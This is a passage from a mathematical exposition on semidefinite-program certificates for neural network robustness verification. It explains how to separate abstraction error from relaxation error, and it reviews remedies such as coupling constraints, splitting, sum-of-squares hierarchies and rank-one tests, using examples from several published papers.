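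The two programs need to have the same $v_Q$, but they do not have to be nested. DeepSDP and the 2018 program both describe ReLU networks exactly, so the difference between their bounds is a lower bound on the relaxation error of the looser one. For networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues report average bounds of 218.8 for DeepSDP and 266.3 for the 2018 program. The 2018 program's average relaxation error was therefore at least 47.5, even though nobody computed the true worst cases.

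*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* contains a larger ablation study, which classifies constraints differently. Brown and colleagues call a constraint "verification-defining" if the completely positive program cannot represent the network without it, and "strengthening" if it can only tighten relaxations of that program. The squared layer equations are verification-defining, but they are redundant in the quadratic program because the unsquared equations imply them. When Brown and colleagues delete the squared equations, or the requirement that products of nonnegative variables be nonnegative, the whole increase in the bound is relaxation error. When they delete the unsquared equations, some of the increase may not be relaxation error, because the squared version of $z - Wx = b$ also allows $z - Wx = -b$, so $v_Q$ may rise too.

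### Constraints that couple neurons

The slope constraint on a pair of neurons, also called a repeated-nonlinearity constraint, takes this form when the slopes lie between 0 and 1:

$$(y_i - y_j)\bigl(y_i - y_j - (z_i - z_j)\bigr) \le 0.$$

For ReLU, write $n_i = y_i - z_i$. The exact description gives $y_i \ge 0$, $n_i \ge 0$ and $y_i n_i = 0$, so the left side becomes

$$(y_i - y_j)(n_i - n_j) = -\,(y_i n_j + y_j n_i) \ \le\ 0.$$

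The constraint is therefore redundant and can reduce only relaxation error. Brown and colleagues split it into two constraints, $y_i n_j \ge 0$ and $y_j n_i \ge 0$. The pair is slightly stronger in a lifted program, because the original constraint allows one of the two averages to be negative if the other offsets it.

In the two-neuron example, the constraint becomes $(y_1 - y_2)^2 \le 0$. Its left side averages $\tfrac12$ over the mixture above, so it excludes that mixture. For any $d > 0$,

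$$d - (y_1 - y_2) = -\tfrac{1}{4d}(y_1-y_2)^2 + d\left(1 - \tfrac{y_1-y_2}{2d}\right)^2,$$

so we can certify every positive bound, and $v_S$ is zero in the limit.

When the same constraint is added to the sectors alone, it rules out $y_1 = 1$, $y_2 = 0$ and lowers $v_Q$ from 1 to 0, so it is not redundant there.

Fazlyab and colleagues introduce the coupling constraint for any function with limited slope, as a way to "refine the quadratic constraint" that describes the activation functions. That description is accurate for tanh, but all their experiments use ReLU, so the improvements they measured from coupling came entirely from reducing relaxation error. They also call most couplings "redundant", meaning that adding them does not improve the certified bound. In the sense used here, all the couplings in those experiments are redundant, even those that improved the bound.

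Describing each neuron separately, as the exact ReLU description does, loses none of the relations among neuron activations. Those relations become weaker only in the lifted program. Khalife and colleagues say that the exact description "treats the ReLU units independently and does not capture relations among neuron activations", but in the same sentence they place the conservatism in the lifted program. The constraints they add within small blocks of neurons are also redundant.

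### Products, bounds and triangle cuts

The product of two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative, so multiplying inequalities already in the description never removes a point it describes, whatever the activation function. If we keep the original inequalities, adding their products can therefore reduce only relaxation error. The products may also not help. Fazlyab and colleagues found no improvement from multiplying the box constraints of different inputs.

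Bounds on a neuron's input are redundant for an exactly described ReLU network. For tanh, whether they are redundant depends on how they are derived. A bound that a certificate proves from the description already holds at every described point, so adding it removes none of them. Interval arithmetic may use more information because it evaluates tanh itself and not only its sector, so adding the resulting bound on $y$ can reduce abstraction error.

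Redundant bounds can still matter, even for a neuron that never switches. Let $x$ range from 1 to 3, so that $y = \max(0,x)$ always equals $x$, and maximize $y - x$. The true maximum is zero, but with the box and the three ReLU constraints the certified bound is $\tfrac18$:

$$\tfrac18 - (y - x) = \tfrac12\, y(x-y) + \tfrac18 (x-1)(3-x) + \tfrac12\left(y - \tfrac x2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The lifted values $G[x] = \tfrac74$, $G[y] = \tfrac{15}{8}$, $G[x^2] = 4$ and $G[xy] = G[y^2] = \tfrac{15}{4}$ attain it. If we know that the neuron is always on, we can write $y = x$, which removes this error. Fazlyab and colleagues use bounds this way when they give always-on neurons a free multiplier on $y \ge z$. They discuss this under the heading "Tightening Relaxations", which is more accurate than their later statement that tighter bounds give "a less conservative description of the ReLU function".

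The triangle cut, $y \le u(z-l)/(u-l)$, follows from the exact ReLU constraints and the bounds $l \le z \le u$. Adding it to a semidefinite program that already contains those constraints and bounds therefore reduces only relaxation error. In a linear program, the cut is part of the description of the ReLU, so removing it would increase abstraction error.

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, add both triangle cuts and a new family of constraints. The quadratic form in each ReLU equality has at most one negative eigenvalue. Let $t$ be the combination of neuron values along the corresponding eigenvector, and let $s$ be the lifted entry for $t^2$. The lifted program guarantees only $s \ge t^2$, and they prove that the relaxation is exact if $s = t^2$ for every such eigenvector. Since that condition is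 not convex, they use bounds $l \le t \le u$ to impose

$$s \le (l+u)\,t - lu.$$

This is the lifted form of $(t-l)(u-t) \ge 0$, another product of valid inequalities. Their formulation represents the activation functions exactly, and the approximation enters when they drop the rank condition. In their conclusion, they nevertheless credit semidefinite methods with "tight approximations of nonlinear activation functions".

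### Finer sectors

Adding or narrowing sectors for tanh removes points that the network cannot produce, so it is the natural way to reduce abstraction error. But the new constraints also change what the S-procedure can prove, so the fall in $v_S$ does not measure how much abstraction error was removed. The comparison of generic and sample-based tanh constraints by Khalife and colleagues therefore shows only the effect on the certified bound. Dividing that effect between abstraction error and relaxation error would also require $v_Q$ for both sets of constraints.

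### Splitting

Another approach is to split the input box into pieces, certify each piece separately, and keep the largest bound. If the activation constraints stay the same, every described point still belongs to the piece that contains its input. The largest $v_Q$ over the pieces therefore equals the original $v_Q$, even when the description is not exact, so splitting reduces only relaxation error.

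The earlier neuron with $x$ between $-1$ and $3$ and objective $y - \tfrac34x$ had a certified bound of $\tfrac78$ and a true maximum of $\tfrac34$. Splitting at zero closes the gap. For $-1 \le x \le 0$ and for $0 \le x \le 3$ respectively, the certificates are

$$\begin{aligned} \tfrac34 - \left(y - \tfrac34x\right) &= y(x-y) + \tfrac34 (x+1)(-x) + \left(y - \tfrac x2 - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac12(x+1)^2, \\ \tfrac34 - \left(y - \tfrac34x\right) &= \tfrac13\, y(x-y) + \tfrac1{12}\, x(3-x) + \tfrac13\left(y - \tfrac x2 - \tfrac32\right)^2. \end{aligned}$$

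Splitting on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative works the same way. Lan and colleagues instead split the range of $t$ at its midpoint. For $t$ between $-1$ and $2$, their constraint allows $s$ to exceed $t^2$ by up to $\tfrac94$ before the split and $\tfrac9{16}$ after it. With enough splits, the bound can in principle reach $v^*$.

Splitting can also reduce abstraction error if we use the smaller ranges to choose new activation constraints, such as narrower tanh sectors. A linear-programming verifier has no relaxation error, so splitting helps it only if we recompute the triangle constraints on each piece.

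The table lists the error that each remedy can reduce in a semidefinite certificate.

| Remedy | ReLU, described exactly | tanh, described approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Products of inequalities already in the description | Relaxation | Relaxation |
| Bounds proved from the description | Relaxation | Relaxation |
| Bounds from other methods | Relaxation | Either or both |
| Coupling constraints between neurons | Relaxation | Either or both |
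| Triangle cuts | Relaxation | Not applicable |
| More or narrower sectors | Relaxation | Either or both |
| Splitting with the same activation constraints | Relaxation | Relaxation |
| Splitting with new sectors on each piece | Relaxation | Either or both |

### Why credit depends on the order

Papers often add remedies one at a time and credit each with the improvement that follows. These credits depend on the order, and so can the type of error that a remedy appears to reduce. The two-neuron example has four descriptions, all with $v^* = 0$:

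| Description | $v_Q$ | $v_S$ | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and sectors | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| Box, sectors and coupling | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Box and exact ReLU | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Box, exact ReLU and coupling | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

If we start with the sector constraints and add the coupling constraint first, it removes an abstraction error of 1, and adding the exact ReLU constraints then changes nothing. If we add the exact ReLU constraints first, they already imply the coupling constraint, but adding it still removes a relaxation error of $\tfrac12$.

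The order in which we add constraints affects how much of the improvement we attribute to each, even when every added constraint is redundant. For the neuron with objective $y - \tfrac34x$, either of the two product constraints found earlier closes the gap of $\tfrac18$ by itself, so we attribute the whole improvement to whichever we add first.

The errors of a given description are not ambiguous in this way, because $v_Q$ and $v_S$ depend only on which constraints it contains. Khalife and colleagues tested three programs on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks: one with exact ReLU constraints, one that added coupling within blocks, and one that also added tighter neuron bounds. The ReLU description was exact in all three, so both successive improvements were reductions in relaxation error. They did not test the tighter bounds without the coupling, so the results do not show how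 much each remedy would contribute by itself.

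## How can the two errors be computed separately?

To separate the errors for a network, we need $v^*$, $v_Q$ and $v_S$. If the network is small, we can compute each value with a solver and subtract. On larger networks, the solvers for $v^*$ and $v_Q$ often don't finish, but an unfinished run still gives bounds, from which we can compute an interval for each error.

### Three solvers

A complete verifier computes $v^*$. For ReLU networks, the usual choice is mixed-integer programming. If a neuron's input $z$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the program gives the neuron a binary variable $a$ and the constraints

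$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

These force $y = z$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. The solver first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program and an upper bound on $v^*$. It then picks one binary variable, solves the problem with that variable fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and keeps splitting this way. It discards any branch whose upper bound is below the best network output found so far. This method, called branch and bound, may have to examine as many as $2^k$ cases when $k$ neurons are undecided.

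Because a tanh neuron has no on and off states to choose between, the verifier splits the input box, or the ranges of the neurons' inputs, and computes new linear bounds on tanh for each piece. These bounds approach the curve as the pieces shrink, so the verifier can find $v^*$ to any chosen accuracy. But halving the range of each of $n$ inputs even once produces $2^n$ pieces.

Computing $v_Q$ requires a global solver for nonconvex quadratic programs, which also uses branch and bound. The solver replaces each product $w_iw_j$ with a new variable and bounds that variable with linear inequalities derived from the ranges of $w_i$ and $w_j$. If those ranges have widths $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the new variable can differ from the true product by at most $\delta_i\delta_j/4$, so splitting the ranges reduces the maximum difference. The number of pieces can again grow exponentially, this time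 with the number of variables that appear in products.

For the standard tanh description, a mixed-integer solver can compute $v_Q$ instead. With $\alpha < \beta$, the sector constraint $(y-\alpha z)(y-\beta z) \le 0$ means that

$$\alpha z \le y \le \beta z \ \text{ if } z \ge 0, \qquad \beta z \le y \le \alpha z \ \text{ if } z \le 0.$$

Both cases are linear, so one binary variable per sector can encode the choice between them. Slope constraints have the same form, with differences between two neurons in place of $y$ and $z$. The box constraints and the bound $1-y^2 \ge 0$ are equivalent to pairs of linear inequalities. Curved constraints, such as the quadratics that Khalife and colleagues fit to samples, still require a quadratic solver.

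A semidefinite solver computes $v_S$, usually with an interior-point method. Lan and colleagues give the cost of one iteration as

$$O(n^3m + n^2m^2 + m^3) \text{ time} \quad \text{and} \quad O(n^2+m^2) \text{ memory}$$

for a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ equality constraints. If $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, doubling the size of the network makes each iteration about 16 times slower. If we also couple every pair of neurons, $m$ grows like $n^2$ and the factor is about 64. This growth is polynomial, but memory can still run out early. The doubly nonnegative relaxation has a constraint for every entry of the matrix, and in *(DNN)^2* the interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

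### When two solves are enough

If the description of a ReLU network is exact, $v_Q = v^*$ and we can skip the quadratic program. A mixed-integer solver gives $v^*$, a semidefinite solver gives $v_S$, and the difference is the relaxation error. For example, Fazlyab and colleagues ran both on 100 random networks with two hidden layers. The true worst case averaged 2.04 and the DeepSDP bound averaged 2.52, so the average relaxation error was 0.48. The experiments in *(DNN)^2* make the same comparison on 100 random ReLU networks for each architecture.

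For tanh and sigmoid networks, we need all three values. No published study appears to report all three for the same networks.

### Intervals for larger networks

When the exact solvers are too slow, we can bound $v^*$ and $v_Q$ from both sides.

An attack gives a lower bound on $v^*$. It typically follows the gradient of the output with respect to the input and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. The network can actually produce every output the attack finds, so the largest is at most $v^*$.

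Similarly, a local search over the described set gives a lower bound on $v_Q$. With sector constraints, we can construct described points layer by layer. Choose an input in the box and a number $t_i$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron. Given the neuron's input, find the lowest and highest outputs that the constraints allow, $y_i^-$ and $y_i^+$, and set

$$y_i = (1-t_i)\,y_i^- + t_i\,y_i^+.$$

These outputs determine the inputs of the next layer. Every choice of the $t_i$ gives a point that satisfies the description, so we can run an ordinary attack that adjusts the $t_i$ as well as the input. Slope constraints complicate this because they link the choices for different neurons.

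To get the upper bounds, we can stop a branch-and-bound run early and take the largest bound among its remaining branches. Any other sound verifier also gives an upper bound on $v^*$, even one that uses a different description.

Suppose these methods give $L^* \le v^* \le U^*$ and $L_Q \le v_Q \le U_Q$, and that we know $v_S$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \max(0,\; L_Q - U^*) \ &\le\ \text{abstraction error} \ \le\ U_Q - L^*, \\ v_S - U_Q \ &\le\ \text{relaxation error} \ \le\ v_S - L_Q. \end{aligned}$$

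Since $v^* \le v_Q \le v_S$, we can sometimes tighten the bounds before using them. For instance, we can replace $L_Q$ with $L^*$ if $L^*$ is larger. If the semidefinite solver also stops early, any valid multipliers give an upper bound on $v_S$ and any allowed lifted matrix gives a lower bound.

Here is an invented example for a tanh network:

| Value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $v^*$ | 2.0, from an attack | 2.3, from a complete verifier stopped early |
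| $v_Q$ | 2.6, from a local search | 2.9, from a global solver stopped early |
| $v_S$ | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The abstraction error is between $2.6 - 2.3 = 0.3$ and $2.9 - 2.0 = 0.9$. The relaxation error is between $3.5 - 2.9 = 0.6$ and $3.5 - 2.6 = 0.9$. They can't both be 0.9, because the total gap is at most $3.5 - 2.0 = 1.5$. Relaxation error makes up between 40 percent ($0.6/1.5$) and 75 percent ($0.9/1.2$) of the total gap.

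These intervals may already be narrow enough to choose a remedy. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 2.5. The bound holds because $v^*$ is at most 2.3, but some described point reaches 2.6, so we need a better description. If the threshold is 3.0 instead, $v_Q$ is below it, and reducing the relaxation error could be enough.

If neither interval is narrow enough, tightening the bounds on $v_Q$ is usually the best use of more computation, because it narrows both intervals, while tightening the bounds on $v^*$ narrows only the interval for the abstraction error.

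For an exactly described ReLU network, the relaxation error lies between $v_S - U^*$ and $v_S - L^*$. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on the error, and any tighter certificate, including one from the ablation test, gives a lower bound.

### Sum-of-squares hierarchies

Certificates with polynomial multipliers give a series of upper bounds on $v_Q$. Let $v_\omega$ be the best bound at order $\omega$, so that $v_1 = v_S$. Each order includes all the certificates of the previous one, so

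$$v_S = v_1 \ \ge\ v_2 \ \ge\ v_3 \ \ge\ \cdots \ \ge\ v_Q.$$

The drop from $v_S$ to any $v_\omega$ is therefore a lower bound on the relaxation error.

The bounds converge to $v_Q$ if the description satisfies the Archimedean condition. This requires the constraints to prove, by a certificate of some order, that every described point lies in a ball of some radius $R$:

$$R^2 - \|w\|^2 = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, q_i + \sum_j p_j\, r_j,$$

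where the $\sigma_i$ are sums of squares and the $p_j$ are any polynomials. Under this condition, a theorem that Putinar proved in 1993 gives a certificate of the same form for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the described set. If $d$ is above $v_Q$, then $d - g$ is such a polynomial, so some order of the hierarchy proves the bound $d$.

A bounded described set doesn't guarantee the condition, but we can always satisfy it by adding a redundant constraint $R^2 - \|w\|^2 \ge 0$ for a large enough ball. For a network with the quadratic box constraints and $y(z-y) \ge 0$ for each neuron, we don't even need to add it. Take the earlier neuron with the two constraints $q_1 = y(x-y) \ge 0$ and $q_2 = (x+1)(3-x) \ge 0$. They prove that $x^2 + y^2 \le 20$, because

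$$20 - x^2 - y^2 = 2q_1 + 4q_2 + (x-y)^2 + 2(x-2)^2.$$

The same argument works for deeper networks. The identity $z^2 - y^2 = (z-y)^2 + 2y(z-y)$ shows that a neuron's output is no larger in absolute value than its input. The input is a linear function of the previous layer, so a bound on one layer gives a bound on the next. Ueda and colleagues derive such a layer-by-layer bound for the lifted matrix.

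The hierarchy's bounds converge to $v_Q$, which may be far above $v^*$. For this neuron and the objective $x/4 - y$, the bounds start at $7/8$ and converge to $3/4$, although the true worst case is $0$.

Higher orders take much more computation because a certificate of order $\omega$ in $n$ variables needs a matrix with $\binom{n+\omega}{\omega}$ rows. For 100 variables, this is 101 rows at order 1, 5,151 at order 2 and 176,851 at order 3. Newton and Papachristodoulou replace the large matrix with several smaller ones, which is possible because each constraint involves only two neighboring layers. If the 100 variables form ten layers of ten, each pair of neighboring layers has 20 variables and needs a matrix with only 231 rows at order 2. The bounds are still valid, but they can be looser than those from the full matrix.

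They tested this on a ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons. With constant multipliers, the method was as accurate as DeepSDP. With second-degree multipliers, it came close to the true output limits, which equal $v_Q$ when the description is exact.

The bound can stop falling from one order to the next before it reaches $v_Q$. To check, we can compare it with the lower bound from a local search. If the two agree, both equal $v_Q$.

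### Semidefinite branch and bound

Branch and bound can also use a semidefinite program to bound each piece. Splitting works because it limits how far apart the points in a mixture can be. If a variable $w$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the lifted constraint for that range gives

$$G[w^2] - G[w]^2 \ \le\ (G[w]-l)(u-G[w]) \ \le\ \frac{(u-l)^2}{4}.$$

The left side is the variance of $w$ in the mixture. If we keep splitting the ranges of all the variables, including the hidden ones, every variance tends to zero. The mixture then approaches a single described point, and the bound approaches $v_Q$.

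Lan and colleagues keep a list of pieces with an upper bound for each and always split the piece with the worst bound. The worst bound on the list is valid for the whole problem, so we can stop at any time and use it. Their algorithm stops as soon as this bound certifies the network, which is sensible for verification. To measure the relaxation error, we have to let it continue until the bound is close to a lower bound from an attack.

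This can take too long even on medium-sized networks. For one network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, an attack showed that at most 86 percent of the test images were robust, and the branch-and-bound method verified 47 percent, so even the sign of the worst-case margin is unknown for 39 percent of them.

For a tanh network, the bound converges to $v_Q$ if we keep the original activation constraints on every piece, and to $v^*$ if we compute new sectors as the pieces shrink. We can therefore measure the abstraction error by running the method both ways and comparing the results. If we mixed the two in one run, we couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from reducing each error.

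### Sequential cuts

Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid a growing list of pieces by adding constraints to one semidefinite program. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Solve the program and find a combination of variables, $t = \phi^\top w$, that has a large variance in the solution.
2. Solve two more semidefinite programs to find the smallest and largest possible values of $t$.
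3. Divide this range into equal parts. On each part, the straight line between the ends of the curve $t^2$ gives an upper limit on the lifted entry for $t^2$.
4. Use a linear program to look for an inequality that holds on every part but that the current solution violates. If there is one, add it and solve again.

Every true network evaluation lies in one of the parts, so it satisfies the new inequality. The added constraints are therefore redundant for an exactly described ReLU network, and the amount by which they lower the certified bound is a lower bound on the original relaxation error.

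In tests on a small flower-classification dataset, the ordinary semidefinite program certified none of the examples for networks with 15 hidden layers. Adding cuts raised this to 60 percent with the number of parts set to 5, and to 100 percent with it set to 20. For networks with 10 hidden layers, each example took between 143 and 166 seconds, more than half of it spent looking for cuts.

Ma and Sojoudi state that the bound converges to $v^*$ as the numbers of iterations and parts go to infinity, though the running time is exponential in the worst case. Their proof relies on the bound falling at each step, but a falling sequence can converge to a value above $v^*$. It is therefore safer to compare the bound with the value an attack reaches before treating it as exact.

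### Numerical problems

All these calculations assume that the solvers return accurate values. An error of $\delta$ in a constraint with multiplier $\lambda$ changes the bound by about $\lambda\delta$, so a small violation can matter if the multiplier is large. Ueda and colleagues found a case in which MOSEK, a commercial solver, violated equality constraints by around $10^{-6}$. They also point out that its settings can allow slightly negative eigenvalues in a matrix that should be positive semidefinite. The reported bound can then be too low, possibly below $v^*$.

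We can correct for this if we have the multipliers. Recompute the leftover quadratic from them, and suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix is $-\varepsilon$ instead of zero. If every described point satisfies $\|w\| \le R$, the leftover is at least $-\varepsilon(1+R^2)$ at those points, so

$$d + \varepsilon\,(1+R^2)$$

is a valid bound. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $R^2 = 10^5$, the correction is about $0.1$, which could be larger than the error we want to measure.

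Mixed-integer solvers have tolerances too, so a very small difference between $v_S$ and $v^*$ doesn't show whether the relaxation is exact. In *(DNN)^2*, a bound counts as tight if it is within $10^{-4}$ of the mixed-integer value.

The low-rank method in that paper also needs a check that its solution is globally optimal. It writes the lifted matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This saves a lot of memory but makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum that is not global. In a maximization problem, the value there is too low, which makes the relaxation error look smaller than it is and may even put the supposed bound below $v^*$. The method therefore searches for multipliers that prove global optimality. Depending on the architecture, it found the global optimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases. In a further 0.075 percent of cases, the bound matched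 the mixed-integer value but the search for multipliers timed out.

### When strong duality fails

Without strict feasibility, the lifted program's value may be below $v_S$. Using it in place of $v_S$ can then understate the relaxation error.

Ueda and colleagues test for this problem by writing the lifted matrix as $X + \lambda I$, with $X$ positive semidefinite, and maximizing $\lambda$. The program is strictly feasible exactly when the maximum is positive. They used 512-bit arithmetic on networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The maximum averaged about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with two layers, $8 \times 10^{-8}$ with six and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ with eight. From ten layers on, it was zero to within numerical error. The six-layer program was therefore strictly feasible, but by a margin smaller than the constraint violations they saw in MOSEK.

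Several changes make the program easier to solve, and they affect the two errors differently. Removing the upper and lower bounds on hidden neurons, which can increase only relaxation error, raised the share of solved problems from 0 to 100 percent at 12 layers. Another change replaces the ReLU equality with $|y(y-z)| \le \varepsilon$, and a third permits slightly negative outputs when $z$ is negative. These last two changes allow points that the network can't produce, so they can introduce abstraction error into a description that had none.

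Ueda and colleagues also measured how much each change loosened the bound, but they averaged only over problems that every method solved. Some methods solved at most 4 percent of the problems at 10 layers and none at 12, so these averages come almost entirely from shallower networks.

### Different bounds on neuron inputs

Many certificates use separately calculated bounds on the neurons' inputs. Fazlyab and colleagues calculate these bounds with interval arithmetic, Ueda and colleagues with a linear bounding method called $\alpha$-CROWN, and Lan and colleagues with the verifier VeriNet. If two papers report different certified bounds for the same network, the difference may come from the input bounds rather than from the semidefinite programs.

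A fair comparison therefore uses the same input bounds in every program. When we compute $v_Q$, the global solver must also use exactly the same constraints as the semidefinite program. If it uses tighter sectors, for example, its answer may be too low, and some of the abstraction error would then be counted as relaxation error.

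## Can the solution of the semidefinite program show which error is present?

Sometimes it can. A semidefinite solver returns a lifted matrix and a set of multipliers along with the bound. If the matrix has rank one, the relaxation error is zero, and running the network once can show whether the abstraction error is zero too. A higher rank does not by itself show which error, if either, is present, but the multipliers can sometimes prove that there is a relaxation error.

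### The rank-one test

Suppose the optimal lifted matrix is $G = vv^\top$ with $v = (1, w)$. Each entry of $G$ is then a product of two entries of $v$, so the lifted constraints are the original quadratic constraints evaluated at $w$. Therefore $w$ satisfies the description, and $g(w)$ equals the lifted optimum. No point that satisfies the description has an objective above $v_Q$, so the lifted optimum is $v_Q$. If strong duality holds, the lifted optimum is also $v_S$, and the relaxation error is zero.

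The point $w$ includes an input $x$. Running the network on $x$ gives a value $c^\top f(x)$ that is at most $v^*$, so the total gap is at most $v_S - c^\top f(x)$. If $c^\top f(x) = v_S$, both errors are zero and $x$ is a worst-case input. With an exact ReLU description, this equality always holds, because $w$ then contains the values the network computes on $x$.

With tanh, the point recovered from a rank-one solution may not lie on the neuron's graph. Suppose we maximize $y = \tanh x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, using only the box and $y(x-y) \ge 0$ to describe the neuron. The certificate that proved $y \le 1$ for a ReLU neuron uses only these two constraints, so it also proves $y \le 1$ here. Its leftover squares, $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ and $\tfrac12(1-y)^2$, are both zero only at $x = y = 1$, so the only optimal lifted matrix is the rank-one matrix of that point. The point satisfies both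 constraints and attains the bound, but the neuron's true maximum is $\tanh 1 \approx 0.76$, so the whole gap of $0.24$ is abstraction error. One remedy is to add a constraint that excludes $(1,1)$, such as a second sector whose lines cross at $(1, \tanh 1)$.

In a deeper network, we can look for the loose neurons one at a time by computing each neuron's input $z_i$ from the recovered values of the previous layer and comparing the recovered output $y_i$ with $\phi(z_i)$. Comparing $y_i$ with the neuron's value in the network run would be misleading, because a mismatch in an early layer changes the values in every later layer.

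If the optimal lifted matrix is unique, a recovered input that misses the bound $v_S$ proves that there is abstraction error, because a network evaluation that attained $v_S$ would give a second optimal matrix. Without uniqueness, some other input might attain the bound, so the miss would not be proof.

For an exactly described ReLU network, we only have to check the part of $G$ that belongs to the inputs. Suppose the inputs have zero variance, meaning that $G[x_i^2] = G[x_i]^2$ for each one. Then the first layer's neuron inputs $z$ have fixed values too, and the lifted ReLU equality gives $G[y^2] = z\,G[y]$. The variance of $y$ is therefore

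$$G[y^2] - G[y]^2 = G[y]\,(z - G[y]) \le 0,$$

because $G[y]$ is at least $0$ and at least $z$. A variance cannot be negative, so it is zero, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

### Extracting a worst-case input

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, build this test into a certificate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For a given input $\bar x$ and radius $\varepsilon$, they bound

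$$L = \max_{\|x - \bar x\| \le \varepsilon} \|f(x) - f(\bar x)\|.$$

They call $L$ the local Lipschitz constant, although it is the largest change in the output, not the ratio of output change to input change. The certificate bounds $L^2$, which is quadratic in the hidden values. This doesn't affect the argument, because lifting makes a quadratic objective linear.

For a layer with inputs $z$ and outputs $y = \max(0,z)$, the vector $r = (1,\, y-z,\, y)$ has no negative entries. Hence, for any copositive matrix $Q$ and any numbers $J_i$,

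$$r^\top Q\, r + 2\sum_i J_i\, y_i(y_i - z_i) \ \ge\ 0.$$

These are their copositive multipliers. Optimizing over copositive matrices is intractable, so they use only matrices $Q$ with nonnegative entries. Each entry is then an ordinary multiplier on the product of two entries of $r$, such as $y_iy_j \ge 0$ or $(y_i - z_i)\,y_j \ge 0$. Adding a positive semidefinite part to $Q$ would not improve the bound, because the leftover quadratic can already absorb it. For a single neuron, restricting $Q$ to nonnegative entries therefore loses nothing, because $Q$ has three rows and every copositive matrix of that size is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a nonnegative one.

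The dual of their certificate is a lifted program. Writing $G[q]$ for the value of a quadratic $q$ after each product is replaced by its lifted entry, the program is

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{G \succeq 0}\ \ & G\bigl[\|f(x) - f(\bar x)\|^2\bigr] \\ \text{subject to}\ \ & G\bigl[\|x-\bar x\|^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon^2, \quad G[y_i(y_i - z_i)] = 0 \ \text{ for all } i, \\ & G[r r^\top] \ge 0 \ \text{ entry by entry}, \quad G[1] = 1. \end{aligned}$$

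Here $f(x)$ stands for the output layer's linear function of $y$. The multiplier program is strictly feasible, so the lifted program has an optimal solution and the two programs' optimal values are equal.

By their Theorem 4, if an optimal $G$ has rank one, the bound equals $L$ and the recovered input is a worst case. In the proof, the first constraint puts the recovered $x$ in the ball. The first row of $G[rr^\top] \ge 0$ gives $y \ge z$ and $y \ge 0$. Together with $y_i(y_i - z_i) = 0$, these inequalities make $y$ the true ReLU output, so $x$ attains the bound.

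The program is too large for networks with hundreds of neurons, so Ebihara and colleagues first shrink the network. Over the ball, the input of neuron $i$ ranges over $\bar z_i \pm \varepsilon\|W_i\|$, where $\bar z_i$ is the input's value at $\bar x$ and $W_i$ is the neuron's row of weights. If this range contains no negative values, the neuron is always on, and they replace it with a linear function. If it contains no positive values, the neuron is always off, and they delete it. The smaller network computes exactly the same outputs on the ball.

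Either network may have the lower certified bound. The reduced program sets $y_i = z_i$ for always-on neurons, while the full program enforces this equality only loosely. However, the reduced program loses the products that involve the removed neurons. Both descriptions are exact on the ball, so any difference between the bounds is a difference in relaxation error.

They report two examples, both with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

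| | Random network | Handwritten-digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | 3, 6, 3 | 784, 500, 10 |
| Neurons in the program | 6 | 26, after reduction |
| Certified bound on $L$ | 0.1088 | 0.1416 |
| Output change at the recovered input | 0.1088 | 0.1416 |
| Solution time | 0.053 seconds | 2,289 seconds |

In both cases the solution had numerical rank one, and the original network attained the bound at the recovered input. For the classifier, the two highest scores at $\bar x$ are 0.7448 and 0.5347. The output vector must move by at least their difference divided by $\sqrt2$, or about 0.149, to make them equal. It can move by only 0.1416, so no input in the ball changes the label.

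These are favorable cases. Applying the on-off test to the published weights of the random network shows that only two of its six neurons can switch within the ball. The classifier's ball is small, with a radius about 1 percent of the length of the image vector.

The classifier also shows why numerical rank can mislead. Its image vector has a squared length of about 99, so the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is close to 100 or more. The ball constraint limits the total variance of the inputs to $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$. Unless the hidden values vary much more than the inputs, the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues is about 10,000 or higher, however loose the relaxation is. That ratio would exceed the threshold of 1,000 that Zhang used in his experiments. A better check is to subtract the outer product of the first column of $G$ with itself and compare what remains with $\varepsilon^2$. Running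 the network avoids this problem, because an input that attains the bound proves exactness whatever the rank.

### Does the test need the new multipliers?

Ebihara and colleagues say that Theorem 4 would not follow from two older sets of multipliers, one due to O'Shea, Zames and Falb and the other to Fazlyab and colleagues, and they consider this an advantage of their own set. Their claim is true of the first set but not of the second.

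The proof uses only $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y_i(y_i - z_i) = 0$. Fazlyab and colleagues' set has multipliers for all three constraints, so they appear in its dual. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* finds the same three constraints when it breaks that set into its basic parts. The set's coupling multipliers only add more valid constraints. Strong duality holds because we can make the matrix inequality strict by choosing large enough multipliers for the equalities, then for the ball, and then a large enough bound. A rank-one solution therefore proves exactness for this set as well.

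O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers come from control theory and apply to any activation function that is zero at zero and has slopes within given limits. For slopes between 0 and 1, they give

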